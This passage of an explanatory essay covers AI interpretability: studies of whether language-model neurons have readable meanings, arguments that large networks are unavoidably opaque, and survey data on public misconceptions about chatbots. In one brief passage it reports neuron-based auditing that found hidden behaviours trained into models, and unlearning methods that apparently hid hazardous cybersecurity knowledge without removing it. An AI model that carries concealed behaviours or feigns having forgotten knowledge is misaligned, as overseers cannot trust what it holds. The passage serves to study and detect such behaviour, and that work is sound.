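Those shares depend on where researchers set the threshold for counting an activation. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that also responds weakly to other voyages, steam engines and technology of the period. Suppose it responds to 1,000 words in a collection of texts and its highest activation is 10. The ten strongest responses are to the *Titanic*, the next 90 are to other voyages and have activations above 4, and the rest are to old machines. If researchers count only the top 1% of responses, they find one meaning. If they count everything above 40% of the maximum, they find a second, related meaning, and if they count every response, they find three.

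They also have to decide whether the same idiom in two languages is one thing or two. The tools can also make a neuron seem to have functions it doesn't have. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's apparently unrelated responses came just before the word "boat", because the neuron was helping to predict it. The tool missed this because it analyzed only the preceding text. Cammarata doesn't put much weight on the exact percentage, and says he included a rough number because early readers felt lost without one.

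### Testing the descriptions

A month later, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, with measurements to back up the essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of them.

The researchers first tested how many activations matter at once. They set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. Loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the loss had been 2, it would have risen to 2.058, and the typical probability of the right token would have fallen from 13.5% to 12.8%.

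This shows that the model's prediction for any one token depends mostly on a small share of the activations. Different neurons are weak on different tokens, so the result doesn't mean that 92.2% of the neurons are useless. The average loss can also hide serious damage to a rare skill. If the loss were 2 on every token and then jumped to 10 on one token in a thousand, the average would rise by only 0.4%. And a neuron can be important without having a meaning that anyone can state.

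Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. They traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron's main mode was for Colorado, but it also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, meaning that they have several unrelated meanings.

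To check a description, the researchers gave it to another model, which had to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. The model was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text. This is an easy test for a neuron that fires on Colorado, because most random passages have nothing to do with Colorado, and even a vague description such as "American places" might score well. Passages about Utah would be harder. Accuracy also means less for neurons that rarely fire. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in a thousand, and the model is wrong 5% of the time whether or not the neuron fires. In a thousand ordinary passages, the model would wrongly predict firing about 50 times, while the neuron would fire about once.

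In the third, stricter test, the researchers disabled a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse. They then replaced its activations with ones that the judge had guessed token by token from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could undo. For example, if disabling the neuron raised the loss by 0.010, of which at most 0.008 was recoverable, the guessed activations would recover about 0.006. To do this, the description had to capture both when the neuron fired and how strongly, well enough to improve the model's predictions.

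But the 73% applies only to strong activations. Tigges and colleagues say that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and that the descriptions become less precise as activations weaken. A good result for one neuron at a time also doesn't show that the model would still work if researchers replaced thousands of neurons with guesses, because the errors could add up.

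In a final test, the descriptions helped a model write text that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions captured something general, because a description that only summarised the known examples would probably not lead to stronger ones.

### What could still make the results misleading

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that several common methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

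Guessing when a neuron fires is vulnerable to this problem, because a neuron in an untrained network might also respond reliably to certain words. The replacement test is less vulnerable, because disabling a neuron in an untrained network would barely worsen its predictions, which are already poor.

The choice of texts matters too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the work by Tigges and colleagues but asks what texts they used. Developers most want to understand a model when it does something unexpected, so testingthewaters suggests testing the descriptions on gibberish, on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A description that works for ordinary web pages could fail on all of these.

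Arora, Wu and colleagues (January 2026) gave neurons some independent support in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They showed that using neurons in the parts of a language model they studied required no more active units than using sparse autoencoders, and they used neurons to trace how a model reaches its answers. But *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an older image network, combinations of neurons chosen by a standard statistical method explained more than single neurons did and were easier for people to understand. Cammarata could reply that old designs produce messy neurons, but the result shows that readable neurons aren't guaranteed.

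### More facts than neurons

Heimersheim has a more basic reason to doubt that neurons will be enough. Language models seem to store more facts than they have neurons, so they can't have a separate neuron for each. To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model has to combine "Michael", "Jordan" and "sport", since "Michael" alone could also refer to the swimmer Michael Phelps. Heimersheim thinks that networks handle such combinations by computing more things than they have neurons, and he doesn't see how they could do that if every neuron had a single meaning. He also worries that the texts that activate a neuron most strongly give a plausible but incomplete picture of what it does.

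Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B makes the word "John" more likely, both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It contributes the same word in both cases, although the prompts alone make it seem to have two unrelated functions. An earlier automated description of when the neuron fires didn't mention John.

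In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. They also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. This partly answers Heimersheim, because neurons with readable meanings can take part in many facts. For example, 1,000 neurons can form about 166 million groups of three, though a network can't necessarily use all those groups without mixing them up. Finding out what the model has learned about the fourth Gospel would also require studying the group rather than the "John" neuron.

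### How other researchers responded

MIT Technology Review collected reactions to Cammarata's essay in October, before the companion paper came out. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises them. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression of the field.

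Potts's description was fair to an essay presented as a working hypothesis, but Tigges and colleagues have since tested parts of it. Cammarata's 90% is an estimate of how many poles have one main job that people can name, while Hilton was estimating how much of the model's workings people understand, which has no agreed measure. The two figures appear to conflict, but they could both be roughly right if naming a neuron's job explains very little of how the model uses it.

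Cammarata has also said that some people took his claims too far. He doesn't think his findings are a full solution, and he considers it an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

### Larger models need more neurons for each word

Tigges and colleagues took their figure of 92.2% from one model. A group that posts as inneratom-ai (2026) ran a similar test on 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. The group let each model's loss rise by the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons the model had to keep for each token. The table shows the four families of dense models, which don't divide their neurons into experts.

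| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In all four families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma still needed more neurons than the smallest, because it has 36 times as many. At five seconds per neuron, reading the descriptions of the neurons needed for a single token would take about 19 hours in the smallest model and nearly 400 hours in the largest.

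The study also found that Goodfire's figure looked better because it excluded the model's shared expert, which processes every token. Tigges and colleagues left that expert untouched and kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%. Including the shared expert raises the figure to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same limit.

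Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may also look more selective than they are because the router sorts tokens before they reach the neurons. In two such models, neurons looked almost as selective when a simple clustering program sorted the tokens instead. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on the model Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

The study counted how many neurons a model needs but did not examine what they mean, and inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% claim separately. The results therefore don't show that the neurons are unreadable. A model could need 286,000 neurons for a token even if every one had a clear description.

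### From single neurons to the whole network

Good descriptions would explain what each neuron responds to and contributes, but not how hundreds of thousands of neurons together produce an answer.

The invented bank's forest of 500 readable decision trees had the same problem. In Lipton's terms, Cammarata's evidence suggests that neural networks may be more decomposable than researchers thought, but not that they are simulatable.

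In *Could a computer scientist build a brain?*, Kerstjens and Zador mention an earlier study of whether a neuroscientist could understand a microprocessor. The researchers simulated an old chip running video games and disabled its transistors one at a time. Some transistors were essential to only one game. It would be a mistake to call one of these the "Donkey Kong transistor", because a transistor is only a switch, and the game depends on how the program uses thousands of them. Neurons in a language model have much more specific functions than transistors, but the "John" neuron shows that a similar mistake is possible.

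Describing every neuron in a network with over a million of them may not get researchers very far in understanding the network. Biologists have had the wiring diagram of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons, since the 1980s, but Henry (2026) notes in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* that people still argue about what the wiring does and why.

The comparison is too harsh in one respect. The worm's diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly each connection acts or how chemicals in the worm's body change its effect. Missing data partly explains why biologists who study the worm are held back, and researchers who study an open language model don't have that problem.

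As a more modest standard than full understanding, testingthewaters suggests asking whether an explanation predicts a model's behaviour better than reading the prompt alone. For example, anyone who reads a prompt asking how to pick a lock can guess that the model might refuse. Descriptions of the model's neurons would pass the test if they helped people predict which of two similar prompts it would refuse.

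Knowledge of single neurons can be useful before anyone understands the whole network. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models. In models trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, neurons helped show that most of the tested methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

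## Arguments that opacity is unavoidable

Some researchers think nobody could ever understand a large network, however good the tools become, and naming neurons and tracing single answers doesn't settle whether they are right. In 2009 the philosopher Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulations, distinguished two kinds of opacity that help state their claim. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know everything relevant to understanding it. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes that knowledge impossible.

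COMPAS was opaque to Eric Loomis but not essentially opaque, because Northpointe could have published the weights. Complexity doesn't always make a model essentially opaque. A clerk with a calculator could work through one decision of the invented bank's 12,301-parameter network in about 34 hours. At the same pace, a single pass through a network with 100 billion parameters would take more than 30,000 years, so no human could follow every step.

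But understanding a network may not require following every step. A person can understand why a kettle boils without tracking each water molecule. If most of the 100 billion multiplications likewise matter only for their combined effect, a person could understand the network without following each one.

### Fitting terabytes into a paragraph

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that too much of a large model matters for anyone to take in. Their reasoning has four steps:

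1. An advanced model's abilities are stored in its weights, which fill terabytes.
2. People can work only with a short explanation, ideally one that fits in short-term memory. That means about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte.
3. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far smaller model could probably do the same job.
4. So an explanation short enough for people is unlikely to capture what the model does.

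People who argue that opacity is unavoidable cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could determine whether an image contains a pedestrian, programmers would have solved the problem long ago.

Hendrycks and Hiscott accept that researchers can compress a model a good deal by picking out its main features. But this loses the long tail of unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. A summary of a self-driving car's network might correctly describe how it responds to every pedestrian on a crossing, but not how it responds to someone pushing a bicycle across a dark motorway.

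Step 2 is the weakest. Engineers don't keep a whole airliner in short-term memory; they write manuals, divide the work and look up what they need. A library of a thousand 300-page books would hold roughly 600 megabytes of text, less than a thousandth of a terabyte. Nobody could hold that library in mind, but an investigator could consult it about a particular failure.

There is also less to explain than the file's size implies. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves note that models often keep most of their behaviour after researchers remove entire layers. This suggests that the weights contain much repetition, which an explanation would have to describe only once.

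They think people can still learn something about large models. They recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons, as meteorologists study weather systems rather than molecules, and say they have used such patterns to make models more honest and harder to attack. Their argument concerns complete, part-by-part accounts of the largest networks. It doesn't apply to the bank's five-line score, which is already about as short as a paragraph.

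### The shortest possible description

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, gives a version of the argument that doesn't depend on the size of the file. It measures a model f by its Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that gives the same output as f for every input. Rao defines an explanation as another function, g, that approximates the model and is simple enough for people to understand. The main theorem is

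if K(g) < K(f) − c, then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x

where c is a constant that depends on the programming language. In other words, an explanation much simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. The proof is short. If g matched f on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f. Then f would have a program shorter than its own shortest program, which is impossible. Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes begins with much the same point.

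K depends on what a model does, not how much space it takes up, so a huge network can be simple. If a network with a billion parameters had learned to apply exactly the five-line score, K would be tiny and a perfect explanation would fit on an index card. At the other extreme, suppose a model takes 20 yes-or-no facts about an applicant, and the bank has decided the result for each of the 1,048,576 possible combinations by tossing a coin. Almost certainly, no program much shorter than the full table of results, about 131 kilobytes, could reproduce this model.

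Most useful models lie somewhere between these extremes, but no general method can calculate K. A researcher who finds a shorter program proves that the model was simpler than it looked, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

The theorem guarantees only one wrong output, which may not matter much. Suppose another model follows the five-line score except on 1,000 of the million combinations, chosen at random, where it gives the opposite output. Listing those exceptions takes more than 10,000 bits, far more than the score. A description that gives only the score leaves out most of the model's shortest program, yet is right about 99.9% of the combinations. The description is excellent if real applicants rarely have the other 0.1%, but if many do, it has the fault that worries Hendrycks and Hiscott.

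Rao also argues that explanations get exponentially longer as the number of inputs grows. If a model's output changes only gradually, one can divide each input's range into steps and list the output for every combination. With 20 inputs and ten steps each, the list has 10²⁰ entries. But this is an upper bound on the length needed, and many models need far less. A weighted sum of 20 inputs also changes gradually, and 21 numbers describe it exactly. Rao also states a minimum length for all such functions, but the weighted sum is a counterexample.

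The weakest premise is Rao's definition of an explanation. People usually want an explanation to answer a question, and a counterfactual can truthfully answer one applicant's question without reproducing the model.

Rao's own framework allows for some of this. One result is that an explanation of a given length can be at least as accurate near one case as across all cases, because any explanation that works everywhere also works near that case.

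The same definition affects Rao's conclusion that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error at once. That would be a problem for a law requiring a short explanation that predicts a system's every output, but the EU court asked for much less in CK's case.

The theorem applies to every machine learning model, as well as to tax tables and railway timetables. People can't shorten any of them indefinitely without introducing errors. The theorem makes full understanding impossible only for models whose shortest program is too long for people to follow, and it gives no way to tell which models those are.

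### How hard it is to find a reason

Even when a short explanation exists, finding it might take too long. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies how much computation it takes to answer several questions about a single decision. One is which facts about the case form a sufficient reason, meaning that together they guarantee the decision whatever the other facts are.

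For example, a bank that requires at least 4 points for a loan refused an applicant who scored 2. The applicant got no points on the first line of the scorecard because of a late payment, earned 4 for low debts, a steady job and old accounts, and lost 2 for making several credit applications in six months.

| Facts held fixed | Highest total possible if everything else changes | Refusal guaranteed? |
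| --- | --- | --- |
| Late payment | 4 | No |
| Several recent applications | 5 | No |
| Both | 2 | Yes |

The two facts together are the shortest sufficient reason for the refusal, because an applicant with both on the form would have been refused whatever else they wrote. A counterfactual explanation would instead name a change that would have got them the loan, and here changing either fact alone would have been enough.

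The late payment alone nearly guarantees refusal, because the bank would refuse the loan in 15 of the 16 possible combinations of answers on the other four lines. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) treats this kind of proportion as a more general form of the test for a sufficient reason.

Finding the shortest sufficient reason for a decision is simple when the model is a points score. You can rank the facts by how strongly they counted towards the decision, then take them from the top until the remaining facts can't reverse the decision. Other models have no shortcut like this that always works, and with 100 facts there are about 10³⁰ sets to consider.

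Computer scientists call a problem tractable, or easy, if the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. For problems in a class called NP, a proposed solution is easy to check, though it may be hard to find. NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class. Nobody knows an easy method for any of them, and an easy method for one would give an easy method for all. Barceló and colleagues obtained these results for models with yes-or-no inputs:

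| Question | Linear formula | Decision diagram | Neural network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is the smallest change that would reverse the decision? | Easy | Easy | NP-complete |
| What is the shortest sufficient reason? | Easy | NP-complete | Believed to be harder still |
| Is this set of facts a sufficient reason? | Easy | Easy | Believed to be hard |
| If some facts are unknown, how many ways of filling them in lead to a yes? | Believed to be very hard | Easy | Believed to be very hard |

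Neural networks are difficult to analyze because they can imitate any logical formula. For example, if x and y are each 0 or 1, a neuron that outputs the larger of 0 and x + y − 1 gives 1 only when both are 1. Connecting such neurons can encode a hard logic puzzle in a network, so that answering a question about the network requires solving the puzzle. Under some further assumptions, Barceló and colleagues also found that the smallest change to an input that would alter the output is harder to find for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

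An argument for unavoidable opacity based on these results would have three steps:

1. Explaining a decision means finding its shortest sufficient reason.
2. No easy method can do this for every neural network.
3. So people can't explain the decisions of neural networks.

The third step doesn't follow, because Barceló and colleagues proved results about the worst case. Some networks are very hard to explain, but a network trained on loans may not be one of them. CORELS, for example, quickly found the best rule list for Broward County, although checking every possible list would have been hopeless. But nobody has shown that large trained networks are generally easy to explain.

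The first step is doubtful too. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) also notes that finding the shortest sufficient reason is hard even for decision trees, which people can read. Anyone can follow an applicant's path through a tree with ten questions, and the answers along that path are always a sufficient reason. They might include ten facts when four would be enough, but that doesn't make the tree a black box. Sufficient reasons can also be longer than they need to be in practice, because their guarantee has to cover combinations of facts that no real person could have.

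Barceló and colleagues don't claim to have found the right definition of interpretability. The result of their comparison between linear formulas and decision diagrams depends on which question is asked.

The results in the table also rest on assumptions, mainly that P ≠ NP, which means that NP-complete problems have no easy method. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it.

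Even if P ≠ NP, these problems may have methods much faster than trying every combination, but these can still be far too slow. Trying every combination of n yes-or-no variables takes 2ⁿ steps, which for n = 10,000 is a number with more than 3,000 digits. A method that takes 2^√n steps would need only about 10³⁰, but no existing computer could finish that many.

### Ideas that people lack

A network might also use ideas that people don't have. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide a network's unfamiliar concepts into those people could learn with effort and those they never could, which they call alien concepts. This suggests an argument for opacity that wouldn't depend on a network's size:

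1. Training can give a network concepts that people don't have.
2. Some of these concepts are important to what the network does, and people could never learn them.
3. People can't understand a computation that relies on concepts they can't learn.
4. So part of what such a network does is essentially opaque.

The first premise is plausible, but it gives little support to the second. Nobody in the Middle Ages had the concept of an electric field, yet schoolchildren now learn it.

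Chess is a good place to look for such concepts, because programs have been stronger than the best players for decades and people have names for many chess ideas. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in the deeper layers, which they describe as drifting towards "alien representations". But the lower accuracy shows only that the researchers had trouble finding human concepts there. The deeper layers may store the same ideas in a form the test missed, or use new ideas that a good player could learn.

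In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could learn new ideas from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. They searched its neural network's activations for directions that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept a concept only if another network could learn it from examples and if it seemed more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

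Four top grandmasters then solved puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0% | 42% |
| Second | 33% | 58% |
| Third | 25% | 42% |
| Fourth | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but each saw only 36 to 48 puzzles in total. The percentages are consistent with 12 puzzles per stage for three of the players and 16 for the fourth. If so, they solved five, three, two and one more puzzles than before, and their combined score would have risen from 13 out of 52 to 24. That increase is unlikely to be luck alone, but the study had no control group, so some of it may have come from practice or from easier puzzles in the last stage. The players also apparently failed to learn one of the concepts.

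The results are good evidence that a concept can be new to the world's best players and still be learnable. They are much weaker evidence that alien concepts don't exist, because the researchers had already discarded concepts that another network couldn't learn. Any alien concept would probably have been among those.

Someone can also find the right move without understanding it. The players learned from examples, not verbal explanations. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports that the players' comments suggested some explicit understanding, though it was hard to judge how complete it was. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that drivers often can't say why they chose one parking space over the next. A grandmaster might similarly pick up AlphaZero's ideas and play better without being able to explain why.

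According to Newsroom America, Mario Krenn of the University of Tübingen, who researches AI in physics, expects that computers will probably soon produce solutions that physicists can't understand. Krenn considers this unacceptable, because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles, and calls the prospect the "dystopia of future science". Science also has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles for teaching people what a network has learned. But Krenn doesn't think the outcome is inevitable, and hopes that tools, perhaps including AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

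The argument from alien concepts applies only to models that form their own concepts. The bank's score and its forest of decision trees use only concepts that people supplied. Language models do form their own concepts, but they learn from text that people wrote, so they probably share more concepts with people than a program that learned chess by itself does.

### Whether networks contain explanations

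Ayonrinde and Jaburi think networks contain explanations of their own answers, which researchers can try to extract. Training data reflects regularities in the world, and they reason that a network that does well on new cases must have picked up some of these regularities, because it can't have memorised cases it has never seen. They compare this to storing an equation and a starting point for a pendulum instead of its position at every moment. In the same way, they argue, the internal steps of a successful network are an implicit explanation of its answers.

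Researchers can hold an explanation to a stricter standard than matching the model's outputs. Two calculators can both give 42 for 6 × 7, one by looking up the answer in a table and the other by repeated addition, but an accurate account of how the first works would be false of the second. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's own. A full printout of the network's activations would meet that standard but be useless to a reader, so the explanation must also be much shorter than the computation. Being shorter isn't enough to make it understandable, since a zip file is shorter than the original and no easier to understand.

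How much an account of a neural network can be shortened depends on what the account is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt a saying that one can only interpret a neural network "at a given scale of precision". Someone who wants to guarantee that a model is safe needs a far more precise account than someone who wants to steer it roughly in one direction. The compression argument is therefore much stronger against guaranteeing safety than against rough steering.

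The weak point in their view, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge, is the step from "the network contains an explanation" to "people can understand it". They call the missing claim the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and offer it as a conjecture without arguing that it is true. The principle is that people could understand everything important about how such a network behaves, or, in its weak form, most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that if even the weak form is false, explaining neural networks to people faces obstacles that can't be overcome.

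Under the conjecture, people have as much time as they need, along with good explanations, memory aids and other tools. A doctor who has to decide tonight whether to trust a diagnosis doesn't have that much time. A network could therefore be understandable in principle, and so not essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense, yet remain a black box to nearly everyone who uses it.

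## Misconceptions about how trained models work

Even experts can't fully explain what happens inside a large language model, but the basic method chatbots use to produce answers has long been public. Surveys suggest that most Americans don't know that method.

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 adults, weighted to match the national population. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a blog post that reanalyses their public data, reports how people thought AI responds to a question:

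| Answer | Share |
| --- | --- |
| It looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| It guesses which words should come next, using patterns it learned | 28% |
| It follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| A person in the background writes each answer | 6% |

The second answer is correct. Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time, and regular AI users did no better than everyone else, at 27%. Yet 86% knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text.

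Chatbots are also what people most often associate with AI. For *What do Americans think AI is?*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 and asked for the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots were named by 29%, robots or science fiction by 8%, and search engines by 3% (Pew Research Center, 2026). Credit scores and hospital risk scores were not among the common answers, so people who call AI a black box may not have those models in mind.

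### Looking answers up in a database

A language model reads some text and calculates a score, s, for every token that could come next. A formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p = e^(s/T) / (the sum of e^(s/T) over all tokens)

T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the text is "The capital of Australia is" and, to keep the example short, the model knows only four words:

| Next word | Score | Probability if T = 0.5 | If T = 1 | If T = 2 |
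| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canberra | 5 | 97.9% | 83.1% | 57.9% |
| Sydney | 3 | 1.8% | 11.2% | 21.3% |
| a | 2 | 0.2% | 4.1% | 12.9% |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.03% | 1.5% | 7.8% |

The program draws one word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next word. At a temperature of 1, about one answer in nine would begin with "Sydney", and the model would continue from that word, perhaps adding that the city lies on the east coast. A current model would give Canberra a much higher probability, but it can make the same kind of mistake on obscure questions.

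A language model working alone produces false statements by the same steps as true ones. It has no stored record to check, whereas a database would return the stored answer or report that it had none. People who think a model looks up facts may therefore trust it too much. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) mentions *Mata v. Avianca*, an American lawsuit in which case citations turned out to have been invented by an AI. In the Searchlight survey, only 51% of respondents knew that AI "hallucination" means making things up.

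The size of language models is also evidence that they aren't databases of their training text. Llama 3.1 8B takes up about 16 gigabytes, but Meta trained it on roughly 15 trillion tokens, which is tens of terabytes of text. The model can't contain more than a small fraction of that text word for word.

Models can reproduce some passages word for word, especially famous ones and standard wording that appears on many websites. If a model gives each correct next word of a 50-word passage a probability of 99%, it will reproduce the whole passage about 60% of the time. At 50% per word, the chance would be about one in a quadrillion. A model therefore doesn't need a database to copy a passage, though the copying can still raise copyright and privacy problems.

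Many chatbots can also search the web or query a database. The model writes a search request, another program runs it and adds the results to the text, and the model continues from there. For example, Lin describes GeneGPT, which gave a language model access to online genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of genetics questions, compared with 0.44 at most for language models without such tools. But the model still writes the final answer word by word, so it can misreport what the search found.

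The correct survey answer can also mislead people, because it describes the form of the output and the first stage of training but little of the calculation behind each word. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the sentence about the state containing Dallas, it used a representation of Texas to get to "Austin". People who dismiss a chatbot as "just autocomplete" overlook intermediate steps like this one.

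A model that predicts words does not have to give bland answers. The program doesn't have to choose the most likely word every time, and a higher temperature setting makes unusual words more common. Lin attributes much of the blandness to companies' choices, including low temperatures and training that favours generic phrasing.

### Rules that programmers wrote

When asked in the Searchlight survey how AI systems learn to write, 33% of people said that "programmers wrote down rules for how to write". Another 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions. Only 39% knew that the systems had learned from huge amounts of text. Older people were more likely to say that programmers wrote the rules, perhaps because most of the software they grew up with worked that way.

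Programmers write the code that defines a network's layers and runs its training, but training sets the weights. For each token in the training text, the procedure adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, which is lower when the model gave that token a higher probability. If the next token is "Canberra" and the model gave it a probability of 83.1%, the loss is 0.19. If a mistaken web page has "Sydney" there instead, the loss is 2.2, and the adjustment makes "Sydney" more likely. No programmer wrote a rule about either city, and the procedure doesn't check whether the text is correct.

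The people who chose typed answers were partly right. After the first stage of training, developers usually fine-tune a model on examples of instructions and good responses, many of them written by people. In another common method, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. This training changes the model's weights rather than adding responses to a list, so the model can answer questions that appear in none of the examples.

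Fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold a model's knowledge and skills, though Lin says people often imagine it as a removable filter on a neutral model. The original model wasn't neutral either, because it had learned from texts that left things out and reflected their writers' values.

Both filters and training censor DeepSeek-R1's answers. In the company's app, filters interrupt or replace answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. These filters are the kind of rules many people imagine a model follows, and anyone who downloads the model can avoid them. The downloaded model may still refuse to answer, because training has built some of the censorship into its weights. There was no line of code to delete to remove this censorship, so outside groups had to fine-tune the model on uncensored answers, which reduced the refusals while preserving its ability to reason.

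Training can also produce rules that look as if a programmer wrote them. CORELS found its three rules for predicting arrests by searching the data, and each is simple enough to include in an ordinary program.

### Learning from every conversation

Suppose someone tells a chatbot, "I'm allergic to peanuts." That sentence could affect later answers in several ways:

| Where the information might be | What happens to it |
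| --- | --- |
| The model's weights | The conversation doesn't change them |
| The current conversation | The program includes the sentence in the text the model reads for each new reply |
| Stored memory | The product may save a note and add it to later conversations |
| Records kept by the company | The company may use them to train a future model, if its policy allows |

If a user says they can't eat peanuts and asks for a recipe ten messages later, the model can avoid peanuts because the earlier message is still part of its input. The input has a maximum length, called the context window. In a very long conversation, the program may drop or shorten the oldest messages, and the model can then suggest peanut sauce. It can also make this mistake in a new conversation, unless the product has saved a note about the restriction.

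A model can still use new information immediately. If someone explains that a "florp" is a left-handed teapot, the model can write a story about florps in its next reply. Researchers call this in-context learning. It changes the activations the model calculates for that conversation but not the model's weights, so the word doesn't carry over to other people's conversations.

For the same reason, someone who corrects a chatbot's mistake shouldn't expect the correction to reach other users. The company might later train on the conversation, but one correction may have little effect compared with the rest of the training data.

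A company may store every message users send to a model, even if the model's weights are fixed. Some people wrongly assume that fixed weights mean no information about them is kept. The American Psychological Association warns authors that the organisation running a generative AI will probably have access to whatever they enter. Lin objects that this treats all products alike, although they store data differently. Lin is right about models that run on the author's own computer, which need not send anything to a company. But the warning is sensible for anyone using a commercial chatbot who hasn't read what the company keeps.

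The bank's loan model is also fixed between training runs. If borrowers' behaviour changes, its predictions can get worse even though the model hasn't changed. Some other machine learning systems keep learning while people use them, such as spam filters that update when someone marks a message as junk.

### Working like a brain

Neural networks are named after nerve cells. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a simplified nerve cell that fires when enough of its inputs are active. Artificial neurons still combine many inputs into one output, and networks learn by changing the strengths of the connections between neurons, as brains are thought to do. Image networks also develop neurons that detect edges and curves, similar to the cells in animals' brains that respond to edges at particular angles.

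An artificial neuron is a short calculation, unlike a real neuron, which is a living cell that sends electrical pulses whose timing matters. A brain is also active even during sleep, while a language model does nothing between requests.

Brains and neural networks also learn differently. Nobody has shown that brains use anything like the calculus that adjusts a network's weights. Large language models train on trillions of words, and a person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 7,600 years to read one trillion. People learn to speak from far less language, with the help of their bodies and other people, and they keep learning throughout their lives.

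These differences make the resemblance between networks and brains too loose to support the common argument that networks must think and feel as people do because they are built like brains. A chatbot's use of "I" is also weak evidence, since developers train models to talk that way, and a model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong.

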